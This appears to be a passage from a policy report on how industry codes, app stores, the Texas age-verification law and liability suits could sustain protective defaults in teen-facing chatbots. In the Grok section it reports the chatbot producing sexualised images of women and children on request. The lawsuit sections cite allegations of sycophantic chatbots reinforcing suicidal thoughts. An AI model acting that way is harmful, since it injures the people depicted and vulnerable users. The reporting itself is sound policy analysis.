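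Large companies with ordinary interest rates can tolerate long delays in detecting violations, as the earlier version of this calculation showed, but a company that may not survive cannot. Suppose a start-up discounts the future at 10% a year and has a 5% chance of closing each month. Its monthly discount factor, *δ*, is then about 0.94, and breaking the code is profitable if rivals take nine months to notice, as they might if the start-up increased flattery gradually.

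Retaliation also takes the protection away from the retaliating company's own users, who did nothing wrong, and a company could mistake a rival's training error for a deliberate breach. Temporary retaliation would do less damage, but one period of it lowers the offender's payoff by at most 2, which is less than the 3 it gained. Two periods are enough only if *δ* is at least 0.82. In an industry with many companies, dropping the default also punishes those that kept their word. Most codes therefore need a penalty that falls on the offender alone, such as a fine, expulsion or a shop's refusal to stock its product.

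### A default that websites could ignore

Do Not Track shows what can happen to a protective default without such a penalty. Starting with Firefox in January 2011, browsers let people attach a short signal to their requests for web pages, asking sites not to track them. By 2018 all the major browsers offered it, according to *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), published by W3C, the body that sets technical standards for the web. But the website or advertising network that received the signal had to decide whether to stop tracking, because the signal itself didn't block anything.

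In mid-2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Its chief privacy officer, Brendon Lynch, called this a step towards "privacy by default" (IAPP, 2012). A lawyer for the Digital Advertising Alliance, which ran the advertising industry's own privacy code, doubted that anyone would obey a signal that users had not chosen.

The alliance made its refusal official that October. According to the Digital Advertising Alliance's *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings*, the associations behind the alliance represented more than 5,000 companies. Under its code, companies were to honour the signal when users had turned it on themselves. But Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track* reports that the alliance did not require companies to honour a preset signal, and that the bodies enforcing the code would not penalise them for ignoring it.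 Honouring a preset in a major browser would have cost advertisers far more than honouring the choices of the few people who searched through a settings menu.

The alliance had a reasonable argument about what the signal meant. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final version of the specification, also says that the signal must reflect a deliberate choice and that presetting it would make it meaningless. However, the specification let websites interpret the absence of a signal as they saw fit, unless the law required otherwise. Companies could therefore track people who had never considered the question, and a preset against tracking did not count without proof that the user had chosen it.

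Yahoo promised to honour the Do Not Track signal but later stopped doing so. eWeek's *Yahoo Backs Away From 'Do Not Track' Despite Its Promise* reports that the company complained that there was no common standard. In April 2015, Microsoft announced that future versions of its browsers would no longer preset the signal (Microsoft, 2015). Lynch explained that websites could argue that a preset signal didn't reflect users' preferences, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft will no longer enable Do Not Track by default*.

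MediaPost's *Microsoft Stops Turning On Do-Not-Track Commands* argues that the preset had backfired by giving advertising companies an easy excuse to ignore the signal. But in January 2019, nearly four years after Microsoft dropped it, the W3C working group gave up on the standard because too few companies had adopted it and there was no sign that more would. Apple removed the signal from Safari the following month, according to the University of Oxford (2020). The main obstacle was probably that honouring the signal cost companies money, while they faced no penalty for ignoring it.

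A browser can block tracking cookies without websites' cooperation, but Do Not Track relied on websites to honor its requests. Chatbot protections that depend on one company acting on another's signal could fail as Do Not Track did. ITIF, for example, proposes a "child flag" that parents would set once on a phone or computer to tell apps that the user is a minor. But ITIF wants Congress to require apps with age-restricted content to check for the flag and block children from that content, whereas websites had no obligation to honor Do Not Track.

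### Chemical plants and video games

The American chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the whole industry's reputation. Its trade association required all members, about 180 companies, to adopt more than 100 management practices. The code set no targets for pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year, and nobody outside the company had to verify it.

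King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using official data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, and in some estimates they reduced them more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and progress quickened after the programme began, but mainly among non-members. The association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the code, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

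Heavy polluters may have joined because they needed help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. Companies join with all their plants at once, so they used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether a given plant would be in the programme. Their working paper found no average reduction in pollution relative to output, with output measured by the number of employees. The published version, with more plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, equal to about four years of the industry's usual reductions. Both versions cover 1988 to 2001, when the programme did not yet require outside certification.

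King and Lenox suggest that a code can act as a "smoke screen" for careless companies, because they get the same badge as careful ones. The maker of a companion app with a poor safety record could likewise have the most to gain from signing a pledge to protect teenagers.

Video-game ratings had much stronger backing. In February 1994 three U.S. senators introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*, which would have created a federal commission to work with the industry on voluntary ratings for a year. After that, the commission could have imposed its own rules. The sponsors offered to withdraw the bill if game makers policed themselves, according to the Roanoke Times. The industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) that year.

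Most retailers won't carry unrated games, so nearly all major publishers submit theirs for rating, as Game Developer explains. The ESRB has had a system of fines and other sanctions since 2000, and in 2006 it raised the maximum fine for hiding a game's content to $1 million, according to its *Our History*.

To check whether shops enforced the ratings, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent children aged 13 to 16 to try to buy games rated M, for players aged 17 and over.

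| Survey | Children able to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2009 report | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

The threat of legislation produced labels within months, but six years later most shops were still selling M-rated games to children. In 2006 the board and leading retailers formed a council to promote enforcement, but the largest fall in such sales between surveys had already happened. FTC (2009) reports that the council sent its own undercover shoppers to members' stores twice a year. These audits may explain some of the later improvement, but not the earlier fall. The FTC's published tests may have contributed to both. In 2005 children were able to buy the games in 35% of attempts at national chains, compared with 63% at local and regional shops, perhaps because chains had more to lose from bad publicity.

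Games were also harder for children to buy than other entertainment with age ratings or warnings. In the 2012 survey, the FTC found that 24% of children could buy a ticket to an R-rated film and 47% could buy a music CD with a warning about explicit content. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2011 that states could not restrict the sale of violent games, yet the figure for games stayed at 13%. Compliance with the code therefore remained steady for at least nine months after the legal threat behind it weakened. These surveys measured only what shops did, and children could still play a game that a parent or an older friend had bought.

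The same rating system has worked less well for loot boxes, random rewards that players buy with real money. Rating bodies in North America and Europe introduced a warning label for them in 2020. *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels* (Xiao, 2023) found compliance rates of 89.1% in Microsoft's online store, 70.3% in Sony's, 54.2% in Nintendo's and 7.1% in the Epic Games Store. An earlier study by Xiao had found 29% on Google Play. No store reached the 95% target, and the wide range suggests that a label's reliability depends heavily on the store.

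Responsible Care and the games code differed in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of penalties. For example, refusing to sell a teenager one game is much cheaper than rebuilding a chemical plant. But King and Lenox point to the nuclear power industry, where a code reportedly reduced the risk of accidents. That industry had few companies and little competition, and a government regulator could act on findings made under the code, as it did in one case by ordering a plant to shut down.

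Some chatbot protections are as easy to test as a shop's age check. Through an industry code, companies could fund monthly tests like those the Youth AI Safety Institute ran on ChatGPT. They also face a threat of legislation, as ITIF counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. But game makers in 1994 could satisfy the sponsors of one bill with one rating system, while chatbot companies face many legislatures with different demands. A code that satisfied one legislature might not stop the others, so the companies have less reason to write a code.

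### What AI companies have promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

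The 16 companies scored 53% on average, from 83% for OpenAI down to 13% for Apple. They did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest overall scores. Membership may help companies keep their promises, but these were also some of the largest developers, with the most staff to document their work.

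Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that companies have followed only half of these commitments. If that figure comes from the same study, the claim is stronger than the study supports, because a company scored zero whenever the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish any. A company may also have good security reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. But the White House set up no monitoring, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the missing points reflect broken promises.

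The scores are also very weak evidence about consumer defaults. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available. None of the 30 questions was about flattery, time spent chatting or romantic role-play. One was whether a company took steps to protect children, and another was whether it took steps to advance privacy. A company could pass both and still weaken a particular default.

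The best-documented promises about teenagers in 2026 come from individual companies. OpenAI wrote its own standard for ChatGPT for Teens, and Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the child safety features at Google and OpenAI as largely voluntary commitments. No rival has agreed to match OpenAI's standard in return, so OpenAI could weaken it without ending a shared code. The Youth AI Safety Institute checks the product from outside, but it has to use test accounts to infer what OpenAI could establish from its own records.

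Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments that suit each company's business and that the public can verify, for instance through a report six months after signing. A chatbot company's promise to "support healthy use" would be too vague to meet this standard. The company could instead promise to show teenagers a reminder after 90 minutes of use, counted across all their chats. A rival or a journalist could detect a breach of that promise in an afternoon.

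### The antitrust limit

The repeated game that could sustain a safety code is also the standard explanation of how a cartel keeps prices high. With the payoffs used here, the code raises each company's profit from 8 to 10, so a court would see two competitors that had agreed to hold back and were earning more for it. The payoffs don't show whether users are better off, which is the main difference between a safety code that protects them and a cartel that exploits them.

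American broadcasters ran into this problem with a code that limited television advertising. Viewers got fewer interruptions, but the limits also made advertising time scarcer and potentially more expensive. The Justice Department sued, and in 1982 a federal court ruled against one provision, which barred advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute. The court held that the provision was illegal in itself because it pushed advertisers to buy more time than they needed. The broadcasters' association then dropped the code's advertising limits. An agreement between chatbot companies to cap the number of advertisements per conversation could invite a similar case.

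AI companies now face a lawsuit over a different kind of alleged agreement, one to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together for the sake of safety. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies six days later. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would dictate reduces the value of their subscriptions.

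Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That pressure is why a company might want an agreement. The case concerns the pace of AI development, not consumer defaults, but the plaintiffs' argument could also apply to a joint promise to make chatbots less flattering if subscribers thought the change made the product worse.

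Amodei had anticipated the legal difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. Both could be right. A company can publish its own test results and restrict its own product without consulting competitors, but it has more reason to seek legal protection before agreeing with them on a common limit or on penalties for breaking it.

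The best argument for an antitrust exemption is that codes without penalties tend to fail, and King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties an industry can impose. An exemption could also reassure cautious lawyers who would otherwise stop companies from comparing evidence of harm. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, takes the opposing view that safety is too important to leave to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. Established companies could also write a code that suits their own products and use it to exclude newcomers.

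The 1994 video-game bill would have exempted the industry's joint work on ratings from antitrust law, but only for developing and distributing voluntary guidelines about sex and violence. The exemption would not have covered any agreement that led to a boycott, such as a pact among retailers to shut out a publisher, though a retailer could decide independently not to stock unrated games. Congress never passed the bill, and the industry built its rating system anyway, so a code that mainly informs buyers may not need an exemption. For chatbots, a shared test of how each product treats teenagers would resemble the game ratings. An agreement on how long a teenager may chat would restrict the product itself and would be much harder to defend without a law supporting it.

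## App store rules

Apple and Google can keep an AI app out of their stores, much as shops refuse to stock unrated video games. Apple's App Store supplies most of the software on iPhones, and Google Play does the same for most Android phones outside China. A chatbot company must accept a store's terms to be listed, and the store can reject its updates or remove its app. A store's rules apply to all the competing apps it carries, including those from small and foreign companies, whereas a voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it.

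Removal hurts a company in proportion to how much it earns through the store. Suppose that in the two-company game, a company earns a share *q* of its profit through one store, and the store removes its app with probability *d* if it drops the default. If its rival keeps the default, the company earns 13(1 − *dq*) by dropping it, which is less than the 10 it earns by keeping it once *dq* exceeds about 0.23. A company that earns 80% of its profit through the store will therefore keep the default if the probability of removal is at least about 29%. A company that earns only 20% there would gain by dropping the default even if removal were certain.

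### App Tracking Transparency

Apple has already imposed one protective default on companies that strongly opposed it. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. Until 2021, apps could read this number unless the user found and changed a setting. Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency with iOS 14.5 in April of that year, and apps must now ask permission before tracking the user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone gives the app a row of zeros instead of the identifier.

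The analytics firm Flurry estimated that about 4% of American users allowed tracking in the first weeks. That figure covered everyone with the update, including people whose apps had not yet asked. Among people who see the prompt, about 44% consent, according to the estimate given earlier. By either measure, far more people were now withholding the identifier than had ever changed the old setting.

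Meta attacked the plan in full-page newspaper advertisements. In February 2022 it estimated that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion that year, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Small businesses lost out too. The economist Guy Aridor and colleagues found that online shops that relied heavily on Meta's advertising lost revenue compared with those that relied on it less. Meta's revenue fell slightly in 2022 but grew by 16% in 2023, after the company rebuilt its targeting to rely less on the identifier, so the first year's loss was not a good measure of the lasting cost.

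The default may have reduced harm as well as tracking. Bian, Pagel and colleagues found that complaints of financial fraud fell in American neighbourhoods with many iPhone users relative to those with few. They attribute this to companies holding less data about people.

Some companies found ways around the rule. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change. The apps contained about as many tracking tools as before, and many still sent out device details that companies could combine to recognise the phone, a method called fingerprinting. Apple forbids fingerprinting, but the researchers found several apps sharing an identifier that an Alibaba subsidiary had computed this way.

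Apple's default, unlike Do Not Track, works without other companies' cooperation because the phone itself withholds the identifier. Fingerprinting persisted because Apple can stop it only by catching the apps that do it. Most chatbot protections are closer to the rule against fingerprinting, because the phone can't enforce them. A phone can refuse an app access to its location or microphone, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own servers, so Apple cannot make them less flattering by changing the phone.

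Apple's motives also came under suspicion, because it sells advertising too. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Apple's own search advertisements accounted for 58% of the iPhone app downloads that came from advertisements, up from 17% a year earlier, according to the analytics firm Branch. Competition authorities in Europe then examined whether Apple had treated rivals more harshly than itself:

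- France's authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It accepted the aim of the prompt but objected to how Apple had carried it out. The prompt did not satisfy European privacy law, so app makers had to ask users for consent a second time.
- Germany's authority took the preliminary view in February 2025 that Apple's definition of tracking was too convenient. It covers data passed between companies, but not data that Apple combines from its own services.
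- Italy's authority fined Apple about €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the double request for consent.

Apple replied that its rule applies equally to all developers, itself included, and warned in late 2025 that it might have to withdraw the prompt in Europe. The authorities' objections did not rule out a protective default that applies to every developer, including the store's owner. But a store that exempts its own products gives opponents a legal argument against the protection, and users could lose that protection.

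### What the stores require of AI apps

Both stores have written rules for AI apps, mostly about data and content. In November 2025 Apple added a rule requiring apps to tell users when their personal data will be shared with another company's AI, and to get explicit permission first. The rule matters more for a companion app that sends users' conversations to an outside model than for ChatGPT, because OpenAI runs its own model.

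Apple also replaced its old age ratings for teenagers and adults with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and gave developers until the end of January 2026 to answer a new questionnaire. Developers have to consider how often a chatbot or AI assistant might produce sensitive content. If an app offers many chatbots, such as user-made characters, Apple's guidelines make its developer responsible for all of them. The developer must filter objectionable material, let people report it and restrict younger users' access to chatbots that exceed the app's rating.

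Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Google Play bans apps that claim to undress people, and its policy on AI-generated content requires an in-app way to report offensive output. None of these rules limits flattery, conversation length or pleading when a user says goodbye, so an app can follow them all and still encourage dependence.

The ratings also depend heavily on what developers report about their own products. According to the complaint in a Florida wrongful death case, Apple's store rated Character.AI as suitable from age 12 until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17+. The app had offered romantic role-play for much of that time. A brief by two campaign groups supporting the Texas law describes chatbots encouraging self-harm in apps that stores present as safe for young teenagers, but the brief is advocacy and doesn't show how common such ratings are.

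Outside checks have covered "nudify" apps, which make sexual images from ordinary photographs, more thoroughly than companion apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 nudify apps in Google Play and 47 in the App Store, and Google and Apple then removed some. *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), from Senator Ossoff's office, cites press coverage of the investigation and asks Apple about its enforcement. These apps broke an explicit rule, and a reviewer could have confirmed it with a single photograph. Detecting a companion app that becomes manipulative after a month would be much harder. Stores may also differ widely in how well they enforce such rules, as they did with loot box labels.

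### Grok and the threat of removal

In early January 2026, people on X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok complied. The New York Times reported estimates that it produced millions of sexualised images within days. *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Senator Wyden's office, states that researchers also found the separate Grok app had reportedly created more than 70 sexualised images of children since August.

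X and Grok appeared to break both stores' rules, but neither store removed them. Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026) reports that on 9 January three Democratic senators demanded that Apple and Google remove the apps "until X's policy violations are addressed". By then X had apparently restricted some image requests from non-paying users, while subscribers kept the tools, according to fastlearningbrainly's *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. Paying customers initially escaped the restriction, as with GPT-4o and Replika's erotic role-play. On 14 January X said that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

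Apple said almost nothing publicly, but it described its private actions in a letter to senators that NBC News obtained in April. Apple had found that both X and Grok violated its guidelines, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. It decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but rejected the first revised version of Grok and warned that it could remove the app, according to the letter as quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple approved a second submission.

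Apple's threat appears to have changed the Grok app, because xAI made further changes after the rejection. But the account comes from Apple, which was answering senators who had accused it of doing too little. Governments were also acting. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general began another on 14 January, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. The EU later banned "nudification" apps by law. X's own restrictions applied to the whole network, so they may owe more to these governments than to Apple.

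The fixes were also incomplete. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a confusing series of moderation changes, some of which users could easily get around. Had Apple made its threat public, other developers would have learned what it would not accept, and outsiders could have tested whether the new version met its demands.

This was a favourable case for store enforcement because the harm was visible, widely reported and probably illegal in many places. Apple still gave xAI several chances. A store would have much less reason to threaten a popular chatbot with removal over a gradual increase in flattery.

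### The Texas App Store Accountability Act

Texas has tried to give app stores a legal duty to control downloads. Its App Store Accountability Act (SB 2420) requires them to verify users' ages. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check* that when someone in Texas sets up an account, the store must place them in one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The store must link each minor's account to a guardian, who approves downloads and purchases. Developers must rate their apps for the same four groups.

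For chatbots, the most useful part of the law may be the age information that stores pass to developers. ChatGPT for Teens protects only the users whom OpenAI identifies as minors, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found that a false birthday can delay that identification for at least a week. A verified age from the store could remove the delay and allow protective defaults to reach more teenagers. However, the law doesn't require a chatbot to treat a 14-year-old more carefully once a parent has approved the download.

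Parents also get a chance to reconsider. A developer must notify the store before making significant changes to its terms of service or privacy policy, including changes that materially alter what the app does. Parents would probably have to approve an app again if it added romantic role-play and its developer rewrote the terms to match, but probably not if it became slightly more flattering each month under the same terms.

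Critics object to the law's effect on everyone else. Judge Robert Pitman of the Western District of Texas blocked it in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect. He compared it to a law requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). Pitman applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim.

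On 28 May 2026, three judges of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the law for the time being. Their two-paragraph order gave no explanation, as Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026) notes. Law professor Eric Goldman, who opposes all laws that require online age checks, objects in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* that such an unexplained order is almost impossible to appeal.

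The Fifth Circuit gave its reasons a week later, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas versus Ken Paxton* (2026), an order of 4 June. The judges treated the law as regulating commercial transactions at most. They reasoned that downloading even a free app is part of a transaction, because users give up their data in exchange and even children must accept the app's terms. Texas therefore needed to show only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its aim of protecting children, which the judges thought it could probably do. They also considered Pitman's injunction too broad, because it stopped Texas from enforcing the law against anyone, not just those who had sued.

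The order is based on a prediction of who will win and does not decide whether the law is constitutional. Two of the three judges supported that reasoning. The third, Catharina Haynes, joined only the sentence that suspended the injunction.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Apple and Google, then went to the Supreme Court. CCIA's *Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) argues that its members already protect children with parental controls and age ratings. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito refused to intervene on 6 July in two one-sentence orders. He gave no reasons, so his refusal doesn't indicate whether the law is constitutional.

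The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal itself on 4 August. *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Texas's lawyer compared app stores to shopping malls and said the law concerns contracts, not content. *CCIA Files Lawsuit Arguing Alabama's App Store Law Likely Violates First Amendment* (Jones, 2026), a CCIA press release of 28 October, still describes the injunction as overridden and mentions no later ruling.

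Each court decision in the case affected how many people the law covered. Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reports that many companies had set their compliance work aside after the December ruling. Apple began checking ages in Texas in June, but only for new accounts, according to Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026). A teenager who had already given a false age could therefore avoid the check by keeping the old account.

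Other states are introducing similar laws on different schedules. Sellers reports that Louisiana has postponed its version until 2027 and that a legal challenge delayed enforcement in Utah. Alabama's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although its attorney general is accepting suggestions until 8 January on how to verify ages. CCIA has also sued to block Alabama's law.

The companies disagree about which of them should check users' ages. *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* (Everett, 2026) reports that Meta, X and Snap supported Alabama's law while Apple and Google fought it. Apple's Tim Cook has argued that parents should supply a child's age when they create the account, which would spare Apple from collecting documents. Meta and X both offer chatbots, and a law aimed at stores moves much of the cost and blame for age checks away from them. The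 law still has an advantage, since one check per phone is less intrusive than one for every app. But Laufer and colleagues showed that a rule for one company can lead another to do less, and an app maker could cite a parent's approval in the store as a reason not to add protections.

### Where a store's power ends

People can use ChatGPT, Grok and Character.AI in a web browser, where the stores' rules don't apply. If Apple had removed Grok, iPhone owners could have used its website, and existing copies of the app would probably have kept working for a while. Removal would still have hurt the company, because a browser is less convenient for daily use and the company would have lost new customers. The threat of removal is weakest against products that people mainly use on the web, as the earlier calculation shows.

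The companies that run app stores also have their own AI products. Google runs both Google Play and Gemini, and a consent rule that applies at download may not cover an assistant that comes with the phone. Apple built ChatGPT into Siri and announced in January 2026 that Google's Gemini models would support Apple's own models. Musk's companies had sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the App Store favoured ChatGPT over Grok. So if Apple had removed Grok, even for a real violation, the removal could have looked like an attack on a partner's rival. Store operators could reduce this suspicion by publishing their reasons and applying the same tests to their own assistants. The European authorities found that Apple had not applied the same standard to itself on tracking.

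App stores also earn money from successful apps. Apple and Google take a commission of up to 30% on many subscriptions bought through apps. At that rate, a chatbot with a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month through its app would earn the store $72 million a year. The stores removed some nudify apps outright but left Grok up while its developer made changes. That could be because they were reluctant to lose a popular app or, more reasonably, because Grok has many legitimate uses and a nudify app has none.

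Finally, governments are making it easier to install apps from elsewhere to weaken app stores' control, which is also what lets a store impose protections. The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones since March 2024. Apple still screens apps in those stores for malware and fraud, but it can't apply its full content rules to them. In February 2025 one such store, AltStore PAL, began offering Europeans a pornography app that Apple would not have allowed in its own store. A companion app that Apple rejected could also be offered through another store, although it would reach fewer people. Rival stores could also compete for developers by setting looser requirements, much as New York's testing businesses competed for drivers. A law like Texas's avoids this problem if it covers every store, because developers then can't avoid its requirements by switching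 stores.

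## Liability for harm

A company that offers its companion app outside the app stores can still be sued. Liability law lets a company choose its defaults but can make it pay for the harm that results. In the two-company game, damages work like a regulator's fine. The expected penalty must still reach 3 to deter both companies, so if the chance of paying is one in ten, the award must be at least 30.

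This calculation assumes that a company that keeps the default pays nothing. If the company can still lose in court, its decision depends on how much the default reduces the expected payment. Suppose keeping the default only halves the chance of paying, to one in twenty. This reduces the expected payment by 1.5, and both companies drop the default even though each then expects to pay 3.

### Three kinds of claim

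In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A company that kept a sensible default can argue that it took reasonable care, and the company pays nothing if the court agrees. Courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, so a company that knows about a danger will struggle to justify leaving out a cheap protection, such as an alert to a parent.

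A product-defect claim is about the product more than the company's conduct. The injured person might argue that the company could have used a safer design or should have warned users of a risk. A rival's protective default could help prove that a safer design was practical, so it may increase the legal risk for companies that lack one. But product liability developed around physical goods, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

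Consumer-protection law bans misleading claims and unfair business practices. State attorneys general can enforce it without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is often the hardest part of a family's case. Kentucky has sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves, and Pennsylvania has sued it over chatbots that allegedly posed as doctors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, sells assets to Disney for US$20 million* (2026). However, a company can reduce its risk of a misleading-claims case by promising less, which makes it harder for careful companies to advertise their protections.

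### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects American online services from many lawsuits over what other people post. If someone defames a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not the forum. The protection covers only information from "another information content provider", and anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as a provider of it.

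A chatbot company's own model generates each reply, so the company appears to be at least partly responsible for it. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Companies can argue that a model recombines other people's writing at the user's request. That argument is stronger for a Character.AI character that a user designed, and weaker if the company's training or hidden instructions produced the harmful reply.

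Plaintiffs can also base their claims on design instead of content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim concerned how Snap designed its own product. A missing age check or a reply that discourages users from leaving could support a similar claim.

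### What the chatbot lawsuits changed

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a manipulative, human-like chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders.

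The defendants relied on the First Amendment and did not raise Section 230 when they asked the court to dismiss the case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned design defects, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in it. She also said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

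CHILD USA, a child protection think tank, cites this ruling as part of an emerging duty to design chatbots against predictable misuse. It is a weaker precedent than that suggests, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and no jury ever tested them. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case that October, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

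At almost the same time as Garcia filed her suit, Character.AI announced pop-ups with a suicide hotline, a reminder after an hour of use and changes to its models for minors. It could not have built these in a day, so it had probably started work earlier, perhaps because it expected the suit and the press coverage. It announced a separate model for teenagers that December, days after families in Texas sued. The lawsuits are a plausible cause of both announcements, or at least of their timing. The ban on open-ended chat for minors came before the settlements, so the settlements are not a plausible cause of it.

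Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google, and that it had relaxed an earlier rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss suicide. If they prove this, the case will be a clear example of competition weakening a protective default. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying Adam got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

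OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September, about five weeks after the Raines sued. The suit probably hastened them, but the company was under other pressure too. In August, 44 attorneys general had warned chatbot companies about romantic role-play with minors. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children. The controls did little to change the default, because the stricter filters came on only when a parent linked an account to the teenager's. OpenAI added automatic protections for teenagers later.

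Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, alleging that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic. This claim treats flattery as a design defect. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that Gemini had contributed to his adult son's death. Lawsuits against several rivals make it less likely that one company can gain by dropping a protective default while the others keep theirs. They can also discourage a company from removing a protection, as they may have done with OpenAI's adult mode.

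### The social media trials

Two trials in March 2026 tested similar arguments against social media companies. In Los Angeles, a young woman said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge had told jurors not to hold the companies liable for what other users posted, so the case focused on features such as endless feeds and autoplay.

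A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety and set civil penalties of $375 million. That amounts to 75,000 violations at the state's maximum of $5,000 each. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and Google said it would appeal the one in Los Angeles.

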